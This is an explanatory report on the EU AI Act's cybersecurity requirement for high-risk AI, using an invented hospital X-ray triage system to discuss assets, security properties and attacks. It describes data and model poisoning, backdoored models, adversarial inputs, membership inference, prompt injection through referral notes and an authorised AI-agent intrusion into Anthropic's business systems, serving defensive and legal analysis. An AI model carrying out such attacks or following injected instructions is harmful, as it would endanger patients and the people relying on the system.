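# Cybersecurity of AI systems under the EU AI Act: assets, threats, and the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights

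## What does the AI Act mean by the cybersecurity of an AI system?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, the EU amended it in July 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Article 1 sets two aims, a working single market for trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. This is the current wording, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and equal treatment.

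Most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act largely leaves them unregulated. It bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, and sets its longest list of requirements for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The cybersecurity requirement, in Article 15, is on that list and applies only to high-risk systems. Article 55 separately covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

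### Models, weights and the system around them

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer can learn to recognise tumours from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. Its developers collect many images that doctors have already labelled and run a training procedure on them. The program predicts an image's label, measures the error, and slightly adjusts a large set of internal numbers to make its next prediction more accurate. It repeats this across the whole collection, often many times.

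Those internal numbers are the weights. The Act calls them "learnable parameters" and defines training data as the data used to fit them. Training produces a model, which is a computation whose structure the developers chose and whose weights were learned from the data. Running the trained model on a new image is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, although some systems continue to learn in use. Developers can also take a model that someone else trained and train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital product may therefore be built on weights from a company that the hospital has never dealt with.

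In law, inference also separates an AI system from other software. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as a script that rejects any form with an empty field, does not infer how to generate its output.

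A hospital that buys AI to help read scans buys a whole system, which fetches images from the scanner, resizes them, runs the model, turns the resulting number into a "suspicious" flag and shows that flag to a radiologist. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that besides the model, an AI system can include user interfaces, sensors, databases and network components. The distinction between system and model matters legally because the Act places its requirements on systems (general-purpose models are the only models it regulates), while most technical research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider has to assess each component separately and then work out how the whole system performs.

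That seems right, because a well-defended model is of little use if anyone on the hospital's network can alter the images before the model receives them. Good checks elsewhere in the system can also make up for some weaknesses in the model. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expects security objectives to apply mainly to the whole system, because nobody can count on perfect protection for a model or a dataset.

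### When a system is high-risk, and who answers for it

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first depends on existing EU legislation on the safety of products such as medical devices, lifts, toys and gas appliances. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the legislation requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The X-ray software would normally qualify in this way, as a medical device.

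"Safety component" covers more than alarms and emergency stops. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. Although its purpose is efficiency, it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. A system that schedules heating around a family's habits does not count, because a malfunction would at worst leave a room cold or raise the bill.

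The Commission issued that draft in May 2026, two months before the amendment. In the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explained that the old definition of a safety component risked covering more systems than the danger justified. AI that serves solely non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, therefore no longer counts as a safety component. But the new text still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas appliance should still be classified as it was in the draft. For cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's legislation, and Article 15 does not bind directly.

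An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing and border control. Listed uses include filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. These systems often endanger people's rights more than their physical safety, since a wrong output can deprive someone of a job or a loan. A provider may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

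The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. The company that sells the X-ray software is a provider, and the hospital that uses it is a deployer. A hospital that built such software for its own wards would be both. The provider must ensure that the system meets Article 15. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff use the system according to the provider's instructions.

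### What Article 15(5) asks for

The cybersecurity requirement takes up a single paragraph, which the July 2026 amendment left as it was. In paraphrase, the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires a high-risk AI system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

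- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data from which a model learns;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component used in training;
- adversarial examples, inputs that someone has designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract or infer training data, weights or hidden instructions;
- "model flaws", a term that the Act does not define.

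Recital 76 gives the reasoning. It is one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but are not strictly binding. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim is resilience against malicious third parties who try to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its "security properties". These usually mean confidentiality (nobody unauthorised learns the information), integrity (data and outputs remain accurate and complete) and availability (the system works when an authorised user needs it).

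The recital's mention of security properties fills a gap in the first sentence of Article 15(5), which is about altering a system. A thief who extracts patients' data from the X-ray model breaches confidentiality without altering anything. The recital covers this loss in general terms, and the article covers it through its list of attacks. Under Recital 76, providers should also take into account, as appropriate, the ordinary computing infrastructure underlying the model and its training data.

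The Act sets no figure for an "appropriate" level of security. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write harmonised standards that turn general requirements like this one into concrete methods. Once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued the draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282), for comment in May 2026, and its definitions are already useful.

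### Vulnerability, threat, attack and risk

Security specialists separate four things that everyday speech tends to run together. All of them can be seen in the X-ray software.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the model's output switches from "suspicious" to "clear" when a few pixels change in a way no radiologist would notice. That is a vulnerability even if no one ever exploits it.

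Nolte and colleagues draw on the EU's Cybersecurity Act, an older law that defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect information systems, their users or other people. In the hospital, the threat might be that an intruder gets into the image archive to make a particular patient's cancer go unnoticed.

CEN and CENELEC define an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain access to it or use it without authorisation. They take this definition from an international security standard. The intruder who changes the pixels in the patient's scan has carried out an attack, even if a doctor catches the error an hour later.

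The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. For the X-ray software, risk depends on how likely it is that someone will alter a scan undetected and how badly a missed tumour would harm the patient. Restricting access to the archive lowers the risk by making a successful attack less likely, but it does not remove the vulnerability in the model.

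The last of these terms can mislead, because CEN and CENELEC also define a narrower "cybersecurity risk", the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to that definition refers to harm to an organisation. Security departments have long thought of risk this way. The Act is concerned with harm to people, and JRC warned in its brief that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. A missed tumour may shorten a patient's life by years but bring the hospital only a complaint, so a risk assessment that counted only the hospital's losses would rank the altered scan far too low.

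### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness as well as cybersecurity, and the same wrong output can be a failure of any of the three. Suppose the X-ray software reads 95% of images correctly in ordinary use. That is its accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

The hospital then buys a new scanner. Its images look slightly different from those in the training data, and the software now reads only 80 of 100 correctly. This unintended drop in accuracy is a failure of robustness, which under Article 15(4) means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Suppose instead that the hospital keeps the old scanner, but someone alters selected images so that the software misreads them. The radiologist may see the same mistake on the screen, but it is now a matter of cybersecurity because someone caused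 it on purpose.

The distinction between the two kinds of failure therefore depends on intent, which is not visible in the output. A hospital that notices a rise in errors will often have to investigate to find out which kind it has. The remedies also differ. Retraining the model on images from the new scanner may well solve the first problem, since the scanner will not change its behaviour in response, but an attacker may. Nolte and colleagues give this as one reason why no provider can guarantee complete protection. They read the Act as slightly more demanding about accidents, which providers can control more.

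The vocabulary is confusing because machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both accidental and deliberate causes, and call resistance to deliberately altered inputs "adversarial robustness". They commonly measure both as the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on changed data (15 points for the new scanner). EU documents once followed a similar usage. The 2019 ethics guidelines that preceded the Act put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission's 2021 proposal first moved it to cybersecurity. Traces of the older usage remain in Recital 27. The Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate causes, and Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's split artificial for that reason. They have a point about consistency between the two laws, but the split does direct providers to look for adversaries as well as faults.

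"AI cybersecurity" can also refer to the use of AI as a tool. Defenders use machine learning to spot intrusions in network traffic, and attackers can use it to find weaknesses in software. Article 15(5), by contrast, is about protecting the AI system itself. Both meanings apply when a defensive tool is itself an AI system, because an attacker can target the tool. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that an AI component intended for cybersecurity could count as a safety component of a product if its failure could endanger people or property.

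## What is there to protect in an AI system?

An asset is anything in or around an AI system that has value and that someone could attack. Recital 76 of the AI Act (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) groups assets into three layers: "AI specific assets", such as training data and trained models; the system's other digital assets; and the underlying computing infrastructure. Attackers can make use of the first layer or exploit vulnerabilities in the other two. The recital gives examples only for the first layer, so a provider has to work out where everything else belongs.

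In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for measures against attacks on all three layers. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems* reproduces the wording, which is close to the recital's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request. It simply refers to Article 15(5), but it requires the drafters to take the Act's recitals fully into account, so the layers remain relevant.

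The draft standard covers only AI-specific security. CEN and CENELEC leave conventional computer security to other standards, though they note that an AI system depends on it too. A provider could therefore comply fully with the draft and still run its model on a server with an outdated operating system.

### An inventory for one hospital

A hospital wants its radiologists to read the most urgent chest X-rays first, and buys a system that ranks them. It is a more elaborate version of the X-ray software described earlier. (The product is invented, but its parts are typical.)

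The vendor took an image model that another company had trained on general photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays from three hospitals, where doctors had graded each image for urgency. The model gives each new X-ray a score between 0 and 1, and images above 0.8 go to the top of the radiologists' worklist. A language model then reads the referral note, looks up the hospital's guidelines and the patient's earlier reports in a document collection called the retrieval store, and adds a line of explanation such as "possible collapsed lung". Before every request to the language model, the software inserts the vendor's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

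OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, guidance from an open project of security specialists, lists twelve kinds of AI-specific asset. The table below applies much of that list to the hospital and adds the other two layers. The third column is a judgement that puts the patients' interests before the vendor's.

| Asset | Layer | Property that matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: the photographs behind the original model | AI-specific | Integrity | Faults can carry over into every product that builds on the model |
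| Fine-tuning data: chest X-rays from three hospitals | AI-specific | Integrity during training, confidentiality afterwards | Altered images distort the model, and the originals remain health records |
| Labels: the doctors' urgency grades | AI-specific | Integrity | A false grade misleads the training even if the image is genuine |
| Test data: graded X-rays that the vendor keeps out of training | AI-specific | Integrity | They are the evidence for the declared accuracy, so altering them can hide a fault |
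| Weights of both models | AI-specific | Integrity | Every score and explanation depends on them |
| Configuration: the 0.8 threshold, image size and similar settings | AI-specific | Integrity | One changed number can reorder the worklist |
| System prompt | AI-specific | Integrity | One changed line can alter every explanation |
| Retrieval store: guidelines and earlier reports | AI-specific | Confidentiality, closely followed by integrity | It holds readable patient records, and its text goes straight into the model's input |
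| Interfaces to the scanner, archive and worklist | Other digital assets | Availability | If a link fails, no ranking reaches the radiologists |
| Logs of images, scores, software versions and user access | Other digital assets | Integrity | Investigators need them to tell an attack from a fault |
| Servers, network and login system | Infrastructure | Availability | Nothing else runs without them |

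Some of these choices could be made differently. The vendor would probably put the confidentiality of the weights first, because they were expensive to produce and a competitor could copy them. For patients, a stolen copy matters mainly because it helps an attacker prepare an attack, whereas altered weights can put any X-ray in the wrong place in the queue.

What needs protecting in the fine-tuning images changes over time. After training, tampering with the stored images cannot affect the model unless the vendor retrains it, but a leak ten years later would still expose the same patients.

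*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) advises that nothing critical should depend on keeping the system prompt secret, because anyone who tries hard enough will read it. A database password, for example, does not belong in the prompt.

The assets to protect include logs and technical documentation, which are easy to overlook. A report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), points out that logs probably contain sensitive data and need protection themselves. More detailed logs help an investigation but also make a theft more damaging. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* treats technical documentation as sensitive, along with training data, test data and model parameters. For example, a vendor's notes on failed experiments could show an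 attacker where the model is weak.

### Secrets that leave through permitted answers

CEN and CENELEC take their definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability from ISO/IEC 27000, the international vocabulary of information security. The definitions are close to the usual meanings, but confidentiality also rules out disclosure to unauthorised processes, such as other programs. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness", and availability means being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". These definitions suit a database well, but each is harder to apply to a trained model.

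Even if the hospital's vendor locked the fine-tuning images away perfectly, the model could still disclose something about them, because its answers depend on them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes how someone can submit a person's data to a model and examine the output to find out whether that person was in the training set. Models often respond a little more confidently to examples from their own training data. If one of the three hospitals was a tuberculosis clinic, learning that a neighbour's X-ray was in the set would suggest a diagnosis. The person asking may have a valid account and break no access rule, so controlling who may open which record, which largely secures confidentiality in a database, is not enough here.

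*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's security against an attacker from its "completeness", which means that it behaves as expected when nobody is attacking it. The paper proves that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness. Roughly, a model is useful because its answers reflect its training data, and for the same reason its answers can reveal that data.

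They suggest leaving private data out of training, or fine-tuning on it and restricting the outputs to people with a right to see them. Both are difficult here, because the vendor needs patients' X-rays to train the model and wants to sell the product to other hospitals. A compromise is possible, since a model can learn what a collapsed lung looks like without memorising any individual patient's X-ray. Darapaneni and colleagues list differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, among the possible protections. It reduces the leak but usually makes the model less accurate.

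### What a matching checksum proves

Before installing the weights, the hospital can check that it has received the right file. The vendor runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string called a checksum. With the widely used SHA-256, the checksum is 64 characters long. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same checksum. The hospital repeats the calculation on its own copy, and if the checksums match, the files are identical. A digital signature adds evidence that the checksum came from the vendor and not from someone who replaced both the file and the checksum.

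But suppose that someone slipped X-rays with false grades into the fine-tuning data in March, and that the vendor trained the model in April and calculated the checksum in May. Applying the training procedure T to the clean data D would have produced the weights T(D). The vendor instead trained on the altered data D′, obtained T(D′), and published the checksum H(T(D′)), where H is the hash function. The hospital calculates the same value. The match shows that the file has not changed since May, but it cannot reveal that the training data was altered in March.

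The ranking can also go wrong when the weights are sound. An intruder who raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 changes only the configuration. A false guideline in the retrieval store can distort the explanations without changing the weights or settings. Checksums on the settings and guidelines would expose both changes if the hospital recorded the checksums beforehand and updates them after every legitimate edit. Checksums on the system's files would not reveal a crafted X-ray, because that attack leaves those files unchanged.

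Examining the weights does not settle the matter either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that poisoned training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, whereas security tools can flag a change to ordinary code. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that inspecting the weights cannot verify a model's integrity at all, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears. That may prove too strong, since Banerjee and Aarne recommend analysing the weights as one defence, though they consider all the defences they recommend seriously underdeveloped. For now the hospital needs other evidence as well, such as records of where the data came from and tests of how the model behaves.

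The word "accuracy" in the definition of integrity is also ambiguous. A perfect copy of a poisoned file is accurate as a copy. In its 2025 request, the Commission uses "accuracy" to mean a system's capability to perform the task for which its makers designed it. Accuracy in that sense is separate from integrity, since a model that misjudges five X-rays in a hundred has lost no integrity if nobody has tampered with it, and a poisoned model may do equally well on the test set.

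### Running and still useless

Many organisations monitor availability by checking whether a system responds. This check would miss an attack that makes the ranking server score every X-ray 0.9 while it still answers within a second. Every X-ray would then go to the "top" of the list, and the radiologists would read them in order of arrival. With 60 X-rays waiting and five minutes for each, an urgent one would wait about two and a half hours on average, because it could be anywhere in the queue.

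This system has arguably lost its availability under the ISO definition, which requires it to be usable as well as accessible. A monitor that measures only response times would not detect the problem. OWASP AI Exchange counts unwanted behaviour as a loss of availability if the attacker wanted to disrupt normal operations, and as a loss of integrity if the aim was to deceive users. This distinction may help to classify attacks afterwards, but the staff looking at the worklist cannot see the attacker's motive.

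Partial failures are harder to spot. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that an overloaded generative system may switch to a smaller model or skip retrieval instead of stopping, so that a loss of availability looks like a drop in quality. In the hospital, the explanations might stop taking earlier reports into account, with no error message. An attacker could cause the overload with "sponge examples", which Bezombes and colleagues describe as inputs built to take unusually long to process.

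Darapaneni and colleagues recommend service agreements that specify a minimum model and require retrieval to work. They also prefer explicit failures to silent ones and propose drills with the AI switched off. A radiology department that has practised sorting X-rays by hand can keep working after shutting down a system it no longer trusts.

### Are three properties enough?

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives one reason for choosing these three properties. In its scheme, confidentiality means that bad data flows do not happen, integrity means that good ones do, and availability means that the system accepts good requests for its resources.

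Some researchers keep to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and treat other properties as part of these three. *From What to How* (2025), a taxonomy of security properties, places authenticity and supply chain integrity under integrity. Villa and colleagues also consider the three properties the most meaningful framework for AI. They extend integrity to cover inputs, model and outputs, and combine all three properties in a single formal game that tests whether an attacker can make the system violate a stated condition.

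The condition has to specify which results are helpful and harmless. Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for complex, multi-purpose systems. Defining them is easier for a narrow product. The hospital could require, for instance, that any X-ray two radiologists call critical appear in the top tenth of the list.

Other publications add further properties, though not always as part of security. Darapaneni and colleagues add authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation (a party cannot credibly deny an interaction afterwards). For agents, AI systems that carry out actions themselves, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) keeps the three properties and adds others, such as "goal integrity" (the agent pursues its authorised objective and no attacker has redirected it). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats accountability and provenance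 as a dimension separate from security. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) limits security to protecting the agent and its resources, and treats safety and functionality as separate properties.

The case for treating authenticity as a separate property looks weak in the hospital. If someone files a genuine X-ray under the wrong patient's name, the image is intact but the record is false. Integrity covers this if "accuracy" applies to the whole record, not just the image file. Naming authenticity in a checklist may still help catch more such cases.

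Traceability lets the vendor establish which hospital supplied the false grades and which versions of the model were trained on them. It differs from the other assets because its absence does not directly harm patients. Bezombes and colleagues describe traceability and human oversight as supporting security, and found in 2023 that existing standards did not fully address the traceability of data and AI components.

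Correct behaviour is the hardest case. OWASP AI Exchange sensibly lists "intended model behaviour" as an asset in its own right. Its integrity is then lost whenever an attacker changes how the model behaves, whichever file or input the attacker used, so a poisoned model is insecure even if its checksum is valid. Errors that no attacker caused, such as a wrong ranking, remain a matter of accuracy, which preserves the Act's distinction between accidents and attacks.

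This reading also fits Recital 76, which mentions changes to a system's behaviour separately from its security properties. CEN and CENELEC define a cybersecurity incident only by its actual or potential effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. A provider who took "integrity" to mean that files are intact could therefore fail to record the poisoned model as an incident.

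### How one compromise leads to another

An attacker can use one asset to reach the next, so a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an intruder who steals a model from a development environment, experiments on it, and then presents a manipulated input to the system in use. In the hospital, the attack could begin with a stolen administrator password that gives access to the server where the weights are stored. Copying the weights doesn't alter them, so the checksum still matches and the worklist looks normal. The thief can then test thousands of altered X-rays on a private computer, without leaving a trace in the hospital's logs, and submit the one that works.

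Attackers can also exploit the retrieval store in other ways. To find relevant passages, the software converts each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, and searches an index of these vectors. OWASP AI Exchange treats the index as a separate asset because someone who can write to it can change which reports the language model receives without editing the reports. Read access is also dangerous, since Darapaneni and colleagues cite research in which most of the original text could be recovered from a vector alone. Deleting a patient's report therefore does little to protect the patient's privacy if its vectors and any saved answers remain.

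Poisoned training data can also corrupt the data used to train the next version of a model. Vendors may collect radiologists' decisions as labels for that version. If a poisoned model ranks certain collapsed lungs as routine, and hurried radiologists accept some of those rankings, the errors enter the new training data with a doctor's apparent approval.

Repairs have to cover everything the attack affected. Restoring the original grades from a backup does not change the model's weights, so the vendor also has to retrain the model and test it on data that the attacker could not reach. Every hospital then has to install the new version, and someone has to recheck the X-rays that the old version ranked as routine.

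## Why is ordinary software security not enough?

Most flaws in ordinary software are easier to repair than the poisoned model described above. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude found one such flaw in 2026, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has reserved memory for, and the surplus overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the surplus carefully can sometimes take over the program.

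A programmer can recognise this flaw without knowing what the program is for. They find the faulty lines, add a check on the length of the data and publish a new version. Everyone who installs that version is safe from the flaw.

Conventional security includes passwords, access rights and network monitoring, but much of it consists of comparing what the software does with what it should do and patching the difference. The argument for separate AI security requirements is that this routine does not work for learned behaviour.

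### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The vendor of the hospital's ranking system can specify that every score lies between 0 and 1 and arrives within a second, but not which arrangements of pixels show a collapsed lung. It trained a model because it could not write that rule. The doctors' grades are examples of the right answer, but there is no written rule for checking the score of an X-ray outside the collection.

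So an attack need not exploit a mistake in the code. Nolte and colleagues point out that the attacks listed in Article 15(5) exploit the default properties of a properly working model. A reviewer could read every line of the ranking software and find nothing wrong, and the hospital would still be vulnerable to an altered X-ray. Nolte and colleagues would therefore read the Act's undefined term "model flaws" to mean flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, not just coding errors.

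The training data adds a second difficulty, because much of it comes from people the vendor does not control. Most ordinary programs also rely on libraries written by outsiders, but a competent reviewer can usually read a change to a library and work out what it does. A false urgency grade in the training data is harder to spot because it looks like a disagreement between doctors.

Language models also do not reliably separate data from instructions. Ordinary programs have had this problem for decades. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database will execute. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the text separately and marking it as data. The hospital's language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it receives the system prompt and the referral note as one run of text. The vendor can train it to ignore commands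 in the note but cannot guarantee that it will, so prompt injection remains possible.

Finally, the vendor cannot correct a model line by line, because no single weight stands for "collapsed lung". If the model ranks one altered X-ray too low, the vendor can add that image to the training data with the right grade and train the model again. This adjusts many weights at once and may change the scores of other X-rays, so the vendor has to repeat its tests. An attacker can also look for a different alteration that still works.

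Hardly any ordinary software has a complete specification. Nobody has written down everything a word processor should do, for example. Ordinary software differs from AI systems because its attackers mostly exploit violations of a few simple rules, such as "never write outside your own memory", that apply to almost any program. For some software, it is now possible to prove that such rules always hold.

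### What can be proved of code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification.

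The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported. OSS-Fuzz tests software by "fuzzing": a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of odd or broken inputs and watches for crashes. A clean result means only that none of the inputs tried so far caused one. OpenNET explains how the project turned these tests into something stronger. Software converted each fuzzing test into a formal specification, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. In symbols, for a test program P,

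for every input i smaller than 64 MB, P(i) finishes without a crash.

The proofs cover 239 such test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). "Crash" here includes memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers build into their code). The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. That is too much for a person to read, but a program called the Rocq Prover checks the steps. During this work, Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

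These guarantees are strong but narrow. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. For example, a library could misread every patient's date of birth and still never crash. Correct behaviour can also be proved if someone has defined it. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the public specification for its format.

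No such document exists for chest X-rays. The vendor could have the software around its model verified, proving that the ranking program never crashes and always returns a number between 0 and 1. The hospital would like proof that every urgent X-ray scores above 0.8, but "urgent" has no definition that a proof checker could use. Proofs can cover more inputs than anyone could test, as they do for all files of up to 64 MB, so the number of possible images is not the obstacle. A learned classifier lacks a specification to prove things against, and Tolmach and Klaus observe that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

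It is possible to state a weaker property without knowing the right answer. Let f be the model and x one particular X-ray that scores above 0.8. One can then try to prove that

for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε, f(x + δ) > 0.8.

Researchers can prove this for some models and images, and such a proof rules out one kind of attack on that X-ray. The proof does not cover changes that exceed ε, such as a slight rotation of the whole image, or future patients' X-rays. It also does not show that the original score was right. If the model had scored an urgent X-ray at 0.3, a similar proof could show that small changes would never raise the score above 0.8.

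### Would the weakness survive without the model?

Some weaknesses of an AI system are conventional software weaknesses. Article 15(5) requires measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities" but does not define them, so a provider needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a non-AI model replaces the AI model. If the vulnerability disappears, it was AI-specific. A non-AI model is one that cannot infer, such as a set of rules that human experts wrote. Rules that a program derived from data do not count as a non-AI model, so a decision tree that software learned from 10,000 patient records is an AI model, while an identical tree that a doctor wrote is not.

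Ludvigsen (2025) reaches a similar result by a different argument in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, finding that most of the inherent weaknesses of language models would be mitigated by replacing them with symbolic AI, which gives only the answers its programmers provided for. But he counts symbolic AI as AI under the Act, whereas Nolte and colleagues treat hand-written rules as the opposite of AI. The line between the two kinds of model is therefore open to dispute even before anyone applies the test.

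The table applies it to four weaknesses in the hospital's system.

| Weakness | With a rule-based program in the model's place | AI-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen administrator password | The thief can still log in | No |
| A model file carrying malicious code | The danger goes if the file goes, but returns if the rules arrive in the same kind of file | Probably not |
| A poisoned set of fine-tuning data | Nothing is learned from the data, so false grades have no effect | Yes |
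| A prompt injection in a referral note | The program follows only its own rules, whatever the note contains | Yes |

The password is the easy case because the test is about the vulnerability, regardless of what a thief takes. This is true even if the thief uses the password to copy the weights, which a rule-based system would not have.

The malicious file is harder to classify. Some model file formats allow the file to contain code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker who publishes such a file can take over the machine of anyone who opens it, without changing the model's behaviour. Taken literally, the test would make this attack AI-specific, because a hospital without a model would have no model file to load. That seems wrong, because the fault lies in the loading routine, and other software that loads files in the same unsafe way has the same fault. The test gives a sensible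 result only if everything except the model stays the same, including how the system loads files.

The answer is clearer for the poisoned data, though an attacker may need an ordinary weakness, such as a badly protected archive, to plant the false grades. Handwritten rules are not entirely immune, since a doctor who had studied the same false grades might write the error into them.

A rule-based program could copy the patient's age and symptoms from fixed fields, but it could not interpret free text as the language model does. Replacing the model therefore removes the prompt injection vulnerability partly by removing the function. The problem is more general, because deleting any feature also removes its weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues do not require the substitute to do the job equally well, and for many language-model products no substitute can.

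A weakness can also depend on two faults. Suppose the hospital's software executed any command the language model wrote, and a sentence planted in a referral note made the model write a harmful command. Replacing the model would remove the danger, so the vulnerability counts as AI-specific. But a programmer could also remove it by stopping the software from executing the model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws caused by a language model's involvement from those in traditional software logic, and criticises earlier studies for counting them together. A provider gains most by checking both whether replacing the model would remove a vulnerability and whether changing the conventional software would, because a conventional repair, where one exists, is usually more dependable.

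Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of a system's vulnerabilities, so where the table has a "no", the provider is still responsible for conventional security, which the draft standard leaves to other standards.

### The case that AI security is mostly ordinary security

Sceptics reply that AI is software running on computers, and that intruders will use whatever route is easiest. An intrusion into Anthropic's systems, made public in October 2026, supports this view. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a young security company that was testing Anthropic under a scheme that invites outside researchers to look for weaknesses.

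The agents got in through the kind of administration, sales, personnel and IT software that most companies buy. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral's draft report lists salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models among the data they reached. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

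According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and turned to tools Anthropic had bought from other companies (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He called the findings significant and said that the risk from connected third-party applications is common, but that Anthropic could have managed it better (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

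The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not fully follow the scheme's rules, while Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to a minimum. The dispute matters little here. The vulnerabilities were conventional under the replacement test, because the flaws in the sales software would have existed even if Anthropic had sold a product unrelated to AI. The intruders used AI, but only as a tool. However, this was a single authorised exercise, and it stopped well short of reaching the model weights.

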